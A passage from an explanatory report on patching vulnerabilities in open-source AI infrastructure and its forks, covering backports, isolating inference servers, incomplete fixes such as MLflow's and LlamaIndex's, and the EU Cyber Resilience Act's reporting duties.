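The VulCoCo paper tests its method only on C, C++ and Java, but much of the code in inference servers and fine-tuning frameworks is in Python. The method should work on Python too, but nobody has shown how well. It also needs source code, so it can't examine the compiled libraries inside Python wheels. And it would probably miss the flaw that LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift share, which is the kind InfraScope looks for.

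### What happened to 400 proposed fixes

Bui and colleagues also searched many more popular projects and submitted 400 fixes to 284 of them. By June 2025, maintainers had merged 75 and closed 89 without merging them. The other 236, or 59%, had received no response. The work led to 15 new CVE identifiers.

Most of the closed requests were about real copies of vulnerable code, but in functions the project never used. Some maintainers wanted proof that an attacker could exploit the flaw, which is hard to provide for someone else's software. Others agreed there was a flaw and wrote their own fix.

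The number without a response is striking because the researchers had chosen active projects with a record of accepting outside contributions. The researchers had already noticed the missing fixes and ported them, so a maintainer only had to review a short change. In most cases nobody did, or at least nobody replied.

An unanswered public request also creates a risk, because anyone who reads it can learn that the project has a known flaw and see the fix. The researchers followed each project's reporting policy and contacted some maintainers privately, but many small projects have no private channel.

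### Release branches and backports

An upstream project can save its users much of this work by maintaining a release branch. Suppose the newest version of a framework is 2.6, but many teams still use 2.3. The maintainers, who know the code, could port the security fix once and publish it as 2.3.1 with no other changes. A team with a fork of 2.3 can then usually merge it with few conflicts.

Each branch adds testing work, and AI frameworks have to work with several versions of CUDA and PyTorch. A project that promises more branches than it can support may mislead its users, as Tan and colleagues' study of unpatched stable branches suggests. It is better to support one older version properly and publish the date when support ends.

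If there is no such branch, software can try to apply the upstream fix to each copy, run the copy's tests and send the result to its maintainer. Bui and colleagues came close to this by generating fixes automatically, though they adapted some to the project by hand. The 75 merged requests show that maintainers will accept such fixes, but a merge doesn't prove that the fix works.

Small, self-contained changes, such as the main DeepSpeed fix, are the easiest to port this way. A more complicated fix might apply without conflicts and still fail, for instance if it calls a checking function that the fork's developers have altered. A backport should therefore come with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

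### Isolating a server until the fix arrives

Operators can make a flaw harder to reach while they wait for a fix. Sysdig recommended that those who couldn't upgrade to LMDeploy 0.12.3, the repaired version, turn off image models or use a proxy to remove or rewrite image addresses in incoming requests. It also recommended limiting the server's outgoing connections to the places it needs, such as model storage and logging.

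It also recommends securing the metadata service, an internal address from which a cloud machine can fetch its own temporary access keys. The attacker tried this address first. On Amazon's cloud, operators can make the service require a session token, which an attacker can't obtain through a flaw like LMDeploy's.

Unlike the other remedies, isolation works even if nobody knows what code is inside the product. It would have blocked attacks on most of the ShadowMQ sockets, including any in forks that no scanner recognises. It is less useful against a malicious model file, which the operator downloads and loads, although limits on outgoing connections could stop the file's code from sending stolen keys to the attacker.

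Isolating a server gives operators time to apply a fix but doesn't replace it, because a server that has to accept public requests can't be cut off completely. Sysdig also advised operators whose vulnerable servers had been exposed to the internet to replace the cloud keys attached to those servers, in case attackers had already stolen the keys.

### Frequent upgrades or frozen versions

An urgent fix takes less work for teams that upgrade often, because each upgrade brings few changes and the team knows the procedure. But the developers of Cursor and Windsurf had months of VS Code changes to catch up on. Frequent upgrades also bring in later repairs when an early one is incomplete, as happened with vLLM's trust_remote_code setting. Xiao and colleagues recommend faster patching for everyone and note that Mozilla has moved its small Firefox updates from roughly monthly to weekly.

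Teams have good reasons to stay on a frozen version besides keeping training results consistent. New features can bring new flaws, and pinned versions protected LiteLLM users from the malicious packages in March 2026. A team that backports only the security fixes also changes very little code and has less to test.

A frozen version stays safe only if somebody checks each new advisory and backports the fixes. Linux distributions have staff for this, but small AI companies often don't, so their frozen versions gradually accumulate known flaws.

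It makes sense for most teams to keep gateways and inference servers up to date, since strangers can send them requests. Training environments can stay on frozen software versions if they run on a network that outsiders can't reach. Even a team that upgrades every week needs a way to install an urgent fix within hours.

### Missing and ineffective patches

Backports and upgrades both depend on the upstream project having a working fix. *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 529 vulnerabilities reported in 75 language-model projects between January 2023 and October 2024. Only 300 had a fix. Maintainers of copies had nothing to port for the other 229 (43%), although the projects may have published fixes for some of them since the study.

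Of the 300 fixes, 24 (8%) didn't work properly and led to 34 further vulnerabilities. The true share is probably higher, because a fix counts as ineffective only if somebody has reported a way around it.

Eleven of the 24 were meant to stop path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning experiments, had such a flaw in its code for deleting stored files. An attacker could disguise part of a file path so that the safety check didn't recognise it. The developers changed the check, but another disguise got past the new version, and the flaw needed a second identifier.

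In another case, a LlamaIndex feature ran Python code generated from a user's question. After a researcher showed that an attacker could use it to run harmful code, the developers blocked code containing certain patterns, such as underscores in names. Attackers could get around this by writing code without underscores. SGLang's SafeUnpickler also had an incomplete blocklist.

An incomplete fix can be worse for a fork than for the upstream project, because the fork's maintainers backport it, mark the flaw as fixed and may never see a later advisory saying the fix was incomplete. Automated backports would spread an incomplete fix to many forks as quickly as a complete one. Maintainers who port a fix should therefore keep watching for new advisories about the same code.

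### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes some of this work a legal duty. It applies to hardware and software ("products with digital elements") that companies supply commercially in the EU, so it would cover a code editor that a company sells there. The Act also covers online services that a product needs to function, but cloud services in general come under a separate EU law.

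Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Article 13(5) will then require manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they use third-party components in their products, including free open-source ones (Springlex, 2024). According to the Act's introductory recitals, a manufacturer could check whether a component gets regular security updates, run its own security tests or search vulnerability databases, although a database search may miss a little-known fork.

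The duty to handle vulnerabilities covers the whole product, including every component. A company that sells a support-desk program with a copy of Anthropic's SQLite server inside would therefore be responsible for dealing with the flaw, even though Anthropic wrote the code and won't fix it.

Recital 34 adds that a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component should tell whoever maintains it and, where applicable, share the fix. If companies do this, upstream projects should receive more repairs from the businesses that profit from their code. The recital doesn't mention other projects that have copied the component, so they would still have to learn about the flaw from the upstream maintainers. If the component has no maintainers, probably nobody will tell them.

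One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Notification with an initial assessment | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
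| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification |

These deadlines are for reporting, not for fixing the flaw. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, they start when the manufacturer, which may first make a quick assessment, is reasonably certain of an attack. Manufacturers don't have to report a known flaw that nobody appears to have exploited, so a one-day vulnerability in a commercial fork can go unreported until someone exploits it.

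The reports go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to national response teams, not directly to the public. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. Once a remedy exists and the manufacturer agrees, ENISA adds publicly known flaws to the European vulnerability database. An entry could help maintainers of other copies if it names the shared code.

The Act's reporting duties cover products already on the market. Its main duties will apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. A security fix doesn't normally count as a substantial modification, but a major new feature can. This makes it easier for companies to keep fixing older products, but it could also give some companies a reason to leave those products on old code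 and backport the fixes.

Open-source developers who don't make money from their software are mostly outside the Act. Accepting donations without seeking a profit doesn't make a project commercial, and neither does publishing regular releases. People who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act, and hosting code on a public repository doesn't by itself make the host responsible for it.

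Lighter rules apply to "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that provide lasting support for software intended for commercial use. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that stewards must start reporting exploited vulnerabilities on 11 December 2027.

These exemptions are sensible, since many volunteers would stop publishing code if they had to maintain it like a commercial product. With the exemptions, the Act won't require volunteers to patch public forks. A company that builds a fork into its product will have to patch it or pay someone else to.
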